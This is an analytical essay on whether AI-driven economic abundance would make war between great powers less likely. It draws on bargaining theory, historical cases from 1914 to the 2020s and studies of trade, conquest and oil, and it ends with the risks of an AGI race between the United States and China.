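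States can get into an arms race without misunderstanding each other. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models states that arm partly to get their way in disputes short of war. The more a state spends on deterrence, the less it has left to enjoy in peacetime, so war becomes relatively more attractive to it and its rival has to arm more to deter it. Great wealth could weaken this loop. A state a thousand times richer than today could spend half its output on arms and still have 500 times today's output left for everything else, so peace would be well worth keeping.

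### Could defence make a rival's wealth harmless?

Drexler concedes in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." But he argues that a richer rival need not be more dangerous, because resources threaten a state only when they are used against it. If states could defend themselves reliably, a rival's larger share of resources would matter little to them.

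His proposal addresses both of Jervis's variables. To make attack and defence easier to tell apart, he suggests "structured transparency", arrangements that reveal certain facts to a rival while keeping others secret. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), he points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to surveillance flights over military facilities and inspections of missile sites, but limited the cameras on the flights and the frequency of the inspections. More flexible versions of these arrangements, combined with forces suited mainly to defence, might provide a way out of the security dilemma.

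Drexler argues that defence could gain the advantage through quantity. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he calls the usual talk of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy offensive and defensive systems on roughly the same scale. With AI and automated factories, states could build defences in huge numbers while verified agreements limited offensive forces. A weapon that would defeat one interceptor might fail against a hundred. He expects governments to become interested in such agreements late in the race, partly because none of them can be confident of winning it, as he argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025).

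A simple example shows how much a state's safety can depend on limits on offensive forces. Suppose a rival has 900 units of output, a state has 100, and each spends the same fraction on its forces. The rival can outspend the state nine to one, so the state is safe only if stopping an attack costs less than a ninth as much as mounting it. If an agreement limits the rival's spending on offensive forces to 1% of its output, or 9 units, the state can match it with 9% of its own output, even if defence costs as much as attack. The rival's wealth is then fairly harmless, but only because of the agreement. Drexler's answer to the security problem therefore assumes the strong institution, or at least the treaty with demanding inspections, that abundance was supposed to make possible.

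Without limits on arsenals, defence might not keep up with attack. A shield that stopped 99% of 500 nuclear warheads would let five through. If cheap production raised the attack to 50,000 warheads, the same shield would let 500 through. China kept its arsenal below 300 warheads for nearly six decades, though it has since built many more. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe attributes the earlier restraint to the fact that further warheads add little once a state can retaliate after any attack. He suspects that AI may be different, with each further advance continuing to bring a military advantage.

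Cheap autonomous drones give another reason for doubt. A blog post by CWPS (2025) argues that they have already made offence dominant, because they can do strategic damage at a fraction of the former cost. MacAskill and Moorhouse count drone swarms among the destructive technologies that faster research could bring, along with new bioweapons. But predictions about new weapons are unreliable, and an article in Military Strategy Magazine warns that people who assess such weapons tend to assume future conditions will resemble the present. Drones can also help defenders by making it hard for troops and vehicles to cross open ground.

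Military strength may also depend less on wealth than either side of this argument assumes. Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that constraints push America's adversaries towards choices that make their forces more lethal than "abundance-driven" Western procurement allows. If so, a rival's larger economy is less threatening than it looks, but a rich state can't count on its wealth to protect it.

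Defences can look like preparations for an attack. A country that could shoot down the missiles its rival had left after a first strike could attack without fearing retaliation. This is largely why the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Drexler proposes that both sides build their defences together and let each other verify them. That may be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, because inspectors can count missile silos, but a change of software might turn a delivery drone into a weapon. Dafoe notes that dangerous uses of AI are harder to separate from beneficial ones, and that inspections have to reveal enough to reassure a rival without revealing anything that would help it attack.

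### Territory, ideology and the survival of governments

Some disputes would remain even if every state felt secure. China's government regards Taiwan as part of China, and a 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" to prevent the island's formal separation. Abundance might reduce the value of the factories in Taiwan that make many of the world's most advanced chips, but it wouldn't change what the island means to Chinese nationalists or how much its 23 million people value governing themselves.

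Economists would normally expect a payment to settle a dispute if one side values the disputed thing more than the other does. Greater wealth may not make such a deal easier to reach. Suppose two states would each give up 5% of their output for an island that one of them owns. If both become a thousand times richer and would still give up 5%, the most the buyer would offer rises a thousandfold, but so does the least the owner would accept.

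Offering money can even make a dispute harder to settle. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about peace deals that compromised values they regarded as sacred. Among people who held those values absolutely, adding a material benefit to the deal increased opposition, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced it.

Scholars disagree about whether any territory is indivisible. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that states can usually find a compromise by linking a dispute to other issues or by making side payments, and that when they can't, domestic politics is often the obstacle. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* goes further and treats every good worth fighting over as divisible. Taiwan's present position gives this view some support. The island governs itself, but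 most countries don't formally recognise it as a state, so each side has part of what it wants.

Dividing something doesn't necessarily settle the dispute. The same blog post describes the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the existing line along their disputed border, which let China keep what it held and gave India less than it wanted. Both economies then grew several times larger. But in 2020, soldiers from the two countries fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, a barren stretch of the Himalayas that neither country needed for its resources, and at least 24 of them died.

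Governments also fight to protect political systems, including their own. The Soviet Union sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep friendly communist governments in power, not to take resources. Drexler cites China's concern for stability and economic gains as a reason to expect it to see the appeal of cooperation. But for China's leaders, stability includes the continued rule of the Communist Party. They might refuse an agreement that promised great wealth if its inspections or the foreign contacts it brought seemed to threaten that rule. Dafoe argues that in a crisis, a leader who believes national honour or the regime's survival is at stake can lose much more by backing down than the material issue in dispute.

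### Status

Rank matters to states even when it brings no extra security. In *Fighting for Status* (2017), the political scientist Jonathan Renshon estimated each country's standing from the diplomatic missions other countries sent to it, giving more weight to missions from high-standing countries. He then compared each country's standing among its peers with the standing its material power would lead it to expect. Countries that fell short were more likely to start conflicts, and those that won tended to gain standing afterwards.

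Embassies are an imperfect measure of status because countries open and close them for many reasons, including trade and existing quarrels. A state that feels slighted may also have other motives to fight. Renshon also ran an experiment with political and military leaders that didn't depend on embassies. Leaders he prompted to worry about losing status were more inclined to keep investing in a failing course of action, although feeling powerful protected some of them from this effect.

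Renshon's theory implies that if all the great powers grew at the same pace, none would have a new reason to expect a higher rank. But making everyone richer wouldn't reduce the gap between the rank a country expects and the rank it gets. A country that grew faster than the rest would expect more deference, and the established powers would have to give up some of their own rank to provide it.

States can, however, compete for prestige in more than one way. The United States and the Soviet Union spent enormous sums trying to be first in space, and the race to the Moon killed far fewer people than a war would have. Dafoe suggests that where prestige drives the AI race, outside organisations might steer it towards more useful achievements. Countries could then compete to cure diseases or to supply cheap energy to poor countries. Each contest would still have only one winner, but a country that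 lost one could try to win another, and the losers would share in the benefits.

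## Has growing wealth made states more peaceful so far?

World output has grown roughly a hundredfold since 1820, and output per person more than tenfold. Rich countries have almost stopped fighting each other for land, which is consistent with the first step in the argument from abundance. But most of them grew rich while nuclear weapons, American alliances and democracy were also spreading, and some still fight wars far from home.

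### Angell and 1914

In *The Great Illusion*, Angell (1910) argued that a modern conqueror could not seize the wealth of the country it defeated. Annexing a province changes its government, but the farms and factories still belong to the same people, so the conqueror's own citizens gain nothing. If the conqueror confiscates the property, it destroys the credit on which both economies depend. In Angell's example, a German army that looted the Bank of England would start a panic that ruined banks in Germany too. As further evidence, he noted that investors paid 96 for Belgian government bonds with 3% interest and only 82 for German ones, although Germany's army was much stronger.

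The World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On* explains that Angell thought war was irrational and that people went on believing in it for naive reasons. People often misread him as saying that war had become impossible, a claim that 1914 would have disproved. Angell (1912) himself wrote in *Peace Theories and the Balkan War* that the illusion was the benefit of war, not its likelihood.

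Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, notes that Angell applied the theory only to fully industrialised nations. Jones also draws the awkward conclusion that if self-interest would force a victorious German army to leave Britain exactly as it was, an invasion would cost the British nothing economically, and they would have no economic reason to resist one.

The First World War bore out Angell's view that a war among industrial countries would not be profitable. It killed about nine million soldiers and brought down the German, Austro-Hungarian, Russian and Ottoman empires. Britain won but ended the war deep in debt to the United States. The prospect of such losses had not prevented the war, even though Britain was Germany's largest export market. German leaders also still expected to gain from conquest. In September 1914, when victory seemed close, the chancellor's office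 drew up war aims that included taking French iron-ore fields and creating a customs union under German leadership.

Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu argued in 2012 that the outbreak of war in 1914 was not a failure of economic ties. They pointed out that the war began among the less integrated states of eastern Europe, and that alliances then pulled in the western powers, which had settled their own earlier crises peacefully. Even on this account, trade did not keep the western powers out once their allies were fighting. The argument that abundance brings peace depends on leaders seeing in time that a war would cost them a great deal. In 1914 leaders went to war even though a best-selling book had already made that point.

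Later data suggest that trade with a particular rival matters more than trade in general. Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig studied military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded heavily with each other, but more likely to fight if they traded heavily with the rest of the world, because each could then replace what the other supplied. AI could have a similar effect if a country's robots made at home what it now buys from its rival, because the country would then lose less by going to war with that rival.

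### Can a conqueror still profit?

Angell underestimated what a brutal occupier could take. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) examined how foreign powers exploited industrial societies, from the German occupation of Belgium in the First World War to Soviet dealings with Eastern Europe during the Cold War. He concluded that ruthless invaders can suppress resistance and make a defeated society work for them. He attributed the small gains from occupying Belgium, and from the first phase of the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, to the occupiers' restraint.

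Research on the German occupation of Europe in the Second World War supports Liberman. According to *Paying for Hitler's War* (Scherner and White 2016), contributions from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, and by 1943 half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Dutch farmers hid perhaps 20–25% of the country's agricultural production, but such evasion did not greatly hamper the occupiers. Germany also mobilised the richer occupied countries more thoroughly than the poorer ones, which is the opposite of what Angell would have expected.

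Liberman deliberately leaves out the cost of winning the territory and retaliation by other states, and he accepts that conquest usually isn't profitable when they are included. Nazi Germany extracted enormous amounts from Europe and still ended the war in ruins. If he is right, rich countries are still worth plundering, but the cost of war and the threat of retaliation protect them.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, found two weaknesses in Liberman's evidence. Liberman could study only countries that had lost, and a population that barely resists an invasion may also barely resist an occupation. What Germany took from France may therefore be a poor guide to what it could have taken from Britain. Liberman's only case from after 1945, the Soviet empire, is also his least convincing. One estimate put the empire's cost as high as 3% of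 Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two thirds of it spent in Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was shocked by a report that subsidies to the East European allies came to 17 billion dollars a year.

Brooks also argued that the most advanced economies have changed in ways that leave less for a conqueror to take. Companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader who seizes one country may get only part of a supply chain. The most skilled workers are often the best able to leave, and machines are much less useful without the people trained to run them. New products need investors who will take risks, and few would do so under a foreign ruler who might confiscate the profits. Brooks thought none of these points was decisive alone, and he applied them only to the most advanced countries. His arguments are deductions, since nobody has conquered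 such an economy.

Most of Brooks's reasons depend on human skill, which AI would make less important. If AI and robots did most research and production, an invader would not have to stop engineers from leaving or find investors for their ideas. It could take over data centres, power stations and automated factories and run them with its own AI. Liberman pointed out that cameras and computer databases help an occupier watch a population, and AI would make that far cheaper. Conquest could therefore become more profitable again.

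The defenders could also disable an automated economy more quickly than French factory owners could have wrecked their factories. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the Dutch company ASML could remotely shut down the chipmaking machines it had sold to Taiwan's largest chipmaker if China invaded. Such a threat deters invaders only if they believe that the owners would carry it out and that they could not soon build replacements themselves.

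### The capitalist peace

Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) is the best-known attempt to measure whether economic development and open markets prevent conflict. It uses data on pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992, recording whether each pair began a militarised dispute in each year. These disputes include threats and shows of force, so most fell far short of war.

Gartzke expected development to have opposite effects at different distances, and the results agreed. In simplified form, his model is

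log-odds of a dispute = a + b₁D + b₂(D × N) + other factors

where D is income per person in the poorer country of the pair, and N is 1 if the two are neighbours and 0 if they are not. For distant pairs, the effect of development is b₁, which was positive. For neighbours, it is b₁ + b₂, which was negative. So richer neighbours had fewer disputes than poorer ones, while richer countries that were far apart had more.

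Gartzke argues that a developed economy gains little from a neighbour's land and minerals, and that an occupation ties up expensive workers. Yet wealth also pays for the ships, aircraft and foreign bases that let rich states intervene far from home, where they tend to fight over other countries' policies and governments.

Gartzke found a peaceful effect of wealth only between neighbours, and the United States and China are not neighbours. For pairs like them the coefficient is positive, meaning that greater wealth is associated with more conflict. Poor countries on different continents rarely clash because they can't reach each other, and wealth can remove that barrier. But American and Chinese forces already meet regularly in the western Pacific, so the coefficient may overstate the danger in their case.

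Countries with open financial markets also had fewer disputes. When Gartzke took this into account, democracy no longer had a statistically significant effect, although many scholars had considered peace between democracies one of the firmest findings in the field. Part of his explanation is that investors flee when a leader in an open economy threatens war. A leader who makes the threat anyway shows determination, and the rival can back down before anyone fights. This mechanism depends on open markets, not on scarcity, so it would not help a country that became immensely rich while keeping its markets closed.

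Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, traced Gartzke's result on democracy to three faults in the analysis. Gartzke's sample left out certain communist countries and the years before 1966, he added controls for regions, and he misspecified the controls for how the risk of a dispute changes over time. Dafoe concluded that the peace between democracies remained one of the most robust statistical patterns in international relations. His criticism of the claim that capitalism explains this pattern away leaves open whether development reduces fights over land.

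Michael Mousseau reported in 2009 that no two countries in which people mostly deal with strangers through contracts had fought a deadly conflict in the modern era. His later chapter in *Assessing the Capitalist Peace* records Dafoe's objection that this was not a "compelling" explanation of the democratic peace. Most of the countries that meet Mousseau's definition have also been American allies, so it is hard to know how much of their peace is due to contracts.

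### What a country makes and what it takes

The source of a state's wealth may matter more than the amount. Markowitz, Fariss and McMahon (2019), in *Producing Goods and Projecting Power*, argue that a state that lives off land rents (income from farmland, oil or minerals) has an economic reason to want more territory, while a state that lives by making and selling things cares more about access to distant markets. The paper tests two predictions: as states depend less on territory, they should fight over it less but invest more in forces that can operate far away.

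Wealth adds to that reach. *Going the Distance* (Markowitz 2013), a study of the years from 1870 to 2000, found that states used force abroad more often and at greater distances as they grew richer or as the cost of doing so fell. China's recent history fits both findings. Its economy has grown more than fortyfold since 1978, as close as any modern great power has come to the expansion Drexler imagined. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but since then it has built the world's largest navy by number of ships and turned reefs in the South China Sea into military bases.

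The shift from land rents to production might also explain why conquest for profit has become rarer. Markowitz, Mulesky and colleagues argue this in *Productive Pacifists* (2020), and add that states that still depend on land rents have a strong economic motive for conquest. Dan Altman (2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare since 1945, but that states have kept seizing small pieces of territory, often hoping the victim won't go to war over them.

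An economy run by AI could make states rely more on land rents again. If machines can supply almost unlimited labour and research, energy, minerals and places to build will still be scarce, and more of the world's income would go to whoever controls them. On Markowitz's theory, great powers would then become more interested in territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect something similar in space, and count races to grab resources there among the dangers of very fast growth.

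### Do states fight over oil?

Oil is a good test of whether states fight over resources because it is valuable, easy to sell and fixed in place, and a conqueror doesn't need a skilled or willing population to pump it. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner compared oil fields' distances from borders with conflicts since the Second World War, reasoning that fields near a border are easier to capture. Conflict was more than three times as likely when one of two countries had oil very close to their shared border as when neither had any. When the oil was far from the border, the risk was not significantly higher than with no oil.

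Emily Meierding, in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020), argues that states rarely start wars to take oil. Fighting damages wells and pipelines, the local population may sabotage what is left, other countries impose sanctions, and foreign oil companies are reluctant to invest. She finds that in most supposed oil wars, the countries fought mainly over something else or the clash over oil was minor. Japan's seizure of the Dutch East Indies during the Second World War and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 come closest to being wars for oil, and she thinks the attacker acted out of desperation in both cases. Japan had lost most of its oil supply to an American embargo.

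These findings can be reconciled because they address different questions. Caselli and his co-authors estimate how much the presence of oil near a border raises the risk of conflict, whatever the two countries say they are fighting about. Meierding asks whether countries fought mainly to get the oil. Oil could make neighbours quarrel more often while seldom being worth a full-scale invasion.

If oil is so easy to exploit, Brooks's argument about skilled workers and supply chains doesn't explain why the strongest countries don't take it from weak ones. In *Crude Calculations* (2021), Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz look for an explanation in the conqueror's own economy. They argue that higher productivity affects the profits of conquest in opposing ways, one of which is that a productive country gives up more when it uses people and equipment to conquer instead of to produce.

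Suppose an oil field yields 1 unit a year, and holding it takes 0.5% of a state's workers and machines. For a state with an output of 100 units, the occupation costs 0.5 units and makes a profit of 0.5. If the state's output rises to 100,000 while the field's yield stays the same, the occupation costs 500 units and makes a loss. If robots also become a thousand times better at occupying territory, the cost falls back to 0.5 and the field is profitable again, but the profit is now only 0.0005% of the state's output, down from 0.5%. This is a version of Drexler's argument, and it holds as long as the resource doesn't become more valuable as the economy grows.

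Oil wealth can also make countries more aggressive. Jeff Colgan found in *Petro-Aggression* (2013) that oil exporters under revolutionary governments start more conflicts than comparable states, because oil money pays for weapons and for keeping the public quiet. A government that got its income from automated industry might need its people's cooperation even less.

### The wars of the 2020s

The world was richer than ever in 2024, but it was not unusually peaceful. That year the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research project that counts wars, recorded 61 conflicts involving at least one government, the most since its data begin in 1946. Most were civil wars, though, and there are far more countries now than in 1946.

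Russia had a lot to lose when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its income per person had roughly doubled since 1999, and in 2021 the European Union bought about 45% of its imported gas from Russia. In response to the invasion, Western governments froze around 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. The invasion fits Markowitz's theory in one respect, since oil and gas provided nearly half of the Russian government's revenue. But Vladimir Putin justified it by citing NATO's expansion and his belief that Russians and Ukrainians are one people, reasons that have little to do with what Ukraine produces.

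Growth can pay for a war that a country already wants, as it did in Azerbaijan. In the early 1990s Azerbaijan lost control of Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region with a mostly Armenian population. An oil boom later made Azerbaijan several times richer, and its military budget overtook Armenia's entire state budget. The lost territory was worth little compared with Azerbaijan's oil income, but in 2020 it used Turkish and Israeli drones to win back much of the land. In 2023 it took the rest in a day, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled.

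The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 followed a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and in June 2025 Israel attacked Iran because of its nuclear programme. Neither conflict was an attempt to seize resources. The United States comes closer to the pattern Gartzke described. In January 2026 its forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in his capital, and President Trump said that American companies would rebuild the country's oil industry. A rich state was intervening far from home to change a government, but it also had an evident interest in oil. A year earlier, Trump had refused to rule out using force to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally, which suggests that a very rich country can still want more land.

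None of these was a war between two rich democracies, so they do not contradict the statistical pattern among such countries. But they are evidence against the broader idea that governments lose interest in territory as their countries prosper.

### How far does the evidence reach?

The effect of wealth is hard to separate from everything else that changed after 1945. France and Germany became rich, democratic and allied at about the same time, protected by American troops and nuclear weapons. Any one of these changes might have been enough to stop them fighting. Peace also helps countries grow richer, which explains some of the link between wealth and peace.

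Before 1945, when most of those other influences were missing, the world's most industrialised states fought each other in two world wars. This counts against the idea that wealth is enough to make states peaceful. A defender of the argument from abundance could reply that these states were not yet rich. Adjusted for prices, the average income in Britain in 1913 was roughly that of India today. Wealth may begin to change what states want only at a much higher level. If so, no great power reached that level until after nuclear weapons had appeared, and we cannot observe the effect of wealth alone in the historical record.

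The statistical studies also mostly compare richer pairs of countries with poorer pairs in the same world, whereas the argument predicts what happens when the whole world grows richer. A state that is richer than others may be peaceful because it likes its position, or because nobody dares to attack it. If every country became richer at the same pace, these advantages would not spread to all of them. A comparison between Norway and Niger is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if both became a thousand times richer.

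The data also don't include incomes close to those Drexler imagined. The richest countries have perhaps a hundred times the income per person of the poorest, while a thousandfold rise from today's level would take annual output per person in the United States from about 85,000 dollars to 85 million. Extending Gartzke's line that far would be guesswork, whether it predicted more peace or more intervention.

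Past growth was also slow enough for governments to learn from experience. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. After Angell's book, Western European governments took about forty years and two world wars to give up trying to conquer one another, and at ten times the speed they would have had about four years to do so.

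## Could the race towards abundance make war more likely first?

A government can expect its country to become far richer and still have a reason to fight now, if it also expects a rival to become much stronger. The argument from abundance is that war would spoil a rich and peaceful future, but a government that fears the transition weighs fighting now against living on whatever terms a stronger rival would later impose.

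### Why states fight when both lose by it

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* is about why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose state A has a 60% chance of winning a war against state B, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10% of the total by fighting. War is then worth an average of 50% of the total to A and 30% to B, so both do better with any settlement that gives A between 50% and 70%.

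Fearon thought that rational states miss such settlements mainly for two reasons. One is private information. Each state knows its own forces and resolve better than its rival does, and has a reason to exaggerate them to get better terms. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.7 while B puts A's chances at 0.4, A will not accept less than 60% and B will not concede more than 50%.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which is that a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain once it has become stronger. A rising state may sincerely offer generous terms, but it can demand better ones later and no court will stop it, so its rival may prefer to fight while the odds are still good. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, applies this to a state that is about to build a superweapon. Its rival might gladly make concessions in return for a promise never to use the weapon, but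 has no reason to believe the promise. This danger is often called the Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of growing Athenian power.

Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that several explanations of war rest on the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The rising state can compensate its rival only with what it has now. If the shift is large enough, the rival expects to lose more than the rising state can offer.

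### How growth changes the motive for a preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose states A and B divide an income of 1 each period, and the winner of a war would take all of it from then on. A would win with probability 0.6 today but only 0.3 from the next period on. Both states value income in proportion to its amount, and each period of delay reduces its value to them by 10%. An income of 1 per period forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

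War now is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to A, before its costs. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most this period's entire income of 1. From the next period, A can insist only on what it could win by fighting then, 0.3 × 10 = 3, or 2.7 after discounting. The best peace A can count on is therefore worth about 3.7, so A attacks unless it expects the war to cost it more than 2.3.

If income rises tenfold from the next period whatever happens, war now is worth 0.6 × (1 + 90) = 54.6 and peace is worth 1 + 0.3 × 90 = 28. Growth therefore widens the gap from 2.3 to 26.6. If every war, now or later, destroyed the same fraction of the economy, that fraction would have to be about 70% to deter A without growth and about 96% with it.

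If a war now would prevent the growth, war is worth only 6 to A and peace is still worth 28, so A waits. That result assumes A could still fight for a share of the larger economy later. If a war at any time would return income to 1, A's threat to fight later is worth only 3, and B could keep 97% of the larger economy without provoking a war.

| | War now | Best peace A can count on | Share of later income A needs | Share A can insist on |
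|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Income stays at 1** | 6 | 3.7 | 56% | 30% |
| **Tenfold growth whatever happens** | 54.6 | 28 | 60% | 30% |
| **War now prevents the growth** | 6 | 28 | 6% | 30% |
| **War at any time undoes the growth** | 6 | 3.7 | 6% | 3% |

In the last case, B could buy peace by promising A just 6% of its later income, and both would be far richer than today. Abundance greatly reduces the share B must promise, but A still has no way to hold B to the promise. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows who will come out ahead.

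The widening gap in the second case also depends on A valuing every unit of income equally. Under Drexler's logarithmic utility, if the loser keeps some income, a tenfold rise in income adds the same amount to the value of every outcome, so the motive for war doesn't change. If extra income loses value faster than under logarithmic utility, growth weakens the motive, even if that growth will come whatever happens.

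### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Power might shift this quickly simply because economies grow at different rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that explosive growth would shorten the time one country needs to outgrow another. If one economy grows by 5% a year and another by 3%, the ratio of their sizes takes about 36 years to double. At ten times those rates, it takes less than five years.

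In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could come to dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But once AI and robots do the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate may itself keep rising. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

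Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that one bloc starts with 60 units and 6% growth and another with 40 units and 4% growth. The larger bloc's share rises to 69% after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 98% after sixteen and a half. The equation gives infinite output soon after that, so something would have to slow the process down, but by then the smaller bloc would hardly count.

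Trade makes it harder for a single country to leave the rest behind. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded freely with one another, they would be the larger bloc. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to pull ahead of the rest. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might get there, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, now one to three, would take the United States to about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

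Copying is a more serious obstacle. Countries behind the frontier can adopt inventions without paying to discover them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Most of the world's factories are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by directing workers in, say, German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own country richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies would be the most likely to make that effort, by extending their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

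A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying. If AI systems took over AI research, no human would know the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone, provided the others did not attack it or cut off its trade. Its rivals would therefore have a reason to attack it or cut off its trade early.

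Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis. Yet a government that expected its share of world output to fall from 40% to 2% would be in A's position. The leader's good intentions would not help much, because that government would have to trust the leader not to use its advantage for as long as the advantage lasted.

### The scramble for space

Control of resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have vastly more energy than all its rivals combined. According to Davidson, it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output would get about 60% of these resources or could take more than 90% by moving first. Even if the resources were divided in proportion to output, a country with 90% of world output when the claims were made would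 keep 90% of them after its rivals had caught up in technology.

A state that expected to catch up eventually would have a reason to stop the leader from expanding into space first. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to claim territory there, but it does not clearly settle who owns the materials or energy that a company collects. Abundance would also do less to calm this contest, because better technology puts more resources within reach.

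### How decisive would a lead be?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "dominance doctrine" for the belief that whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. Governments that believed this would expect a shift in power about as large and fast as possible.

Fearon himself doubts that AI would bring about such a shift between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a state with superintelligence could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. A disarming first strike would need a great many things to go right, and no one could rehearse it under realistic conditions. The defender could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from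 outside networks or choose its moves by tossing a coin, which no intelligence could predict. If missile defences became nearly perfect, the defender could try to smuggle bombs into the attacker's country instead. Fearon worries more about AI helping terrorists to make biological weapons.

A government might act on its fears even if Fearon is right. In another chapter of the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND that provide some evidence for this. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a large advantage wanted more aggressive responses. This is weak evidence of what a real government would do, because people playing officials in an exercise don't bear the consequences of a war.

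How fast power shifts depends heavily on how fast AI spreads through economies and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if AI spread gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states could probably keep up militarily. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives.

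The Industrial Revolution is a mixed precedent. Gradual change preserved the balance of power only among states that adopted the new technology. Britain never came close to dominating France or Germany, which also industrialised. But China did not industrialise at the time, and British steamships helped defeat it in the war of 1839–42.

In the two-state example with constant income, B can compensate A for a fall of up to 4.4 percentage points in A's chance of victory in one period. If the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 came in seven equal steps, A would never have a reason to attack, even if war cost nothing. But if income is about to rise tenfold whatever happens, B can compensate A for a fall of only 0.44 points, because A's loss of strength affects a much larger future income while B still has only today's income to offer. Slow diffusion therefore keeps the peace in this example only if power shifts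 slowly compared with income growth.

### Would either side strike first?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises used to justify an American race to superintelligence also make that race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. Either country would have to act before the project succeeded. A nuclear attack would invite destruction in return, but either might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons and hope that the conflict would stay limited.

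They concede that a race might avoid this danger under any of three conditions. The rivals might not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the premise. The project might be secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the United States could not count on victory.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers a preventive war possible but gives several reasons for doubt. Officials who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a determined rival, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. The risk would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI systems were rapidly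 improving themselves. Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger, since the island is already the most likely place for a war between the United States and China.

AI also makes Fearon's problem of private information worse. Governments struggle to judge a rival's AI systems because tests of their capabilities are often misleading. *Triple Risk* adds that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its networks were already compromised. Both sides could then expect to win.

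Scholars disagree about whether faster development would help. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Of the two causes of war in the bargaining theory, a faster race reduces uncertainty by shortening the period before AGI but worsens the commitment problem by making the shift in power more abrupt, while a slower race does the reverse.

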